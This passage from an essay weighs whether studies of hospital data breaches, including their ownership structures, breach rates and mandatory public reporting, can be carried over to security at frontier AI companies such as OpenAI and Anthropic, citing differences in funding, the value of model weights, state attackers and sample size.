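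Findings about ownership are harder to apply to AI companies. A nonprofit hospital has no investors, while OpenAI and Anthropic have both investors and a public purpose. They may have the benefits of both arrangements or the faults of both, and hospital data can't show which. Frontier developers also have far more money than charities. The proceeds of Anthropic's share offering would fund the Internet Archive for more than a thousand years, so a charity's lack of money explains little about a frontier developer's security.

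Hospitals have nothing like model weights, and they face different attackers from frontier AI companies. Their attackers are mostly criminals who want a ransom, and who may go elsewhere if a hospital is slightly better defended than its neighbours. A state agency that wants one particular model will not settle for another developer's model because it is easier to breach.

The small number of frontier AI companies may be the hardest difference to overcome. In the sample used by *Beyond the click*, hospitals reported a breach in about 3% of the years observed, so researchers needed thousands of observations to learn anything. Following five AI developers for ten years would provide fifty. Researchers can study hospital breaches only because the law requires hospitals to report them to a public list, and no such list exists for thefts of model weights or research secrets.
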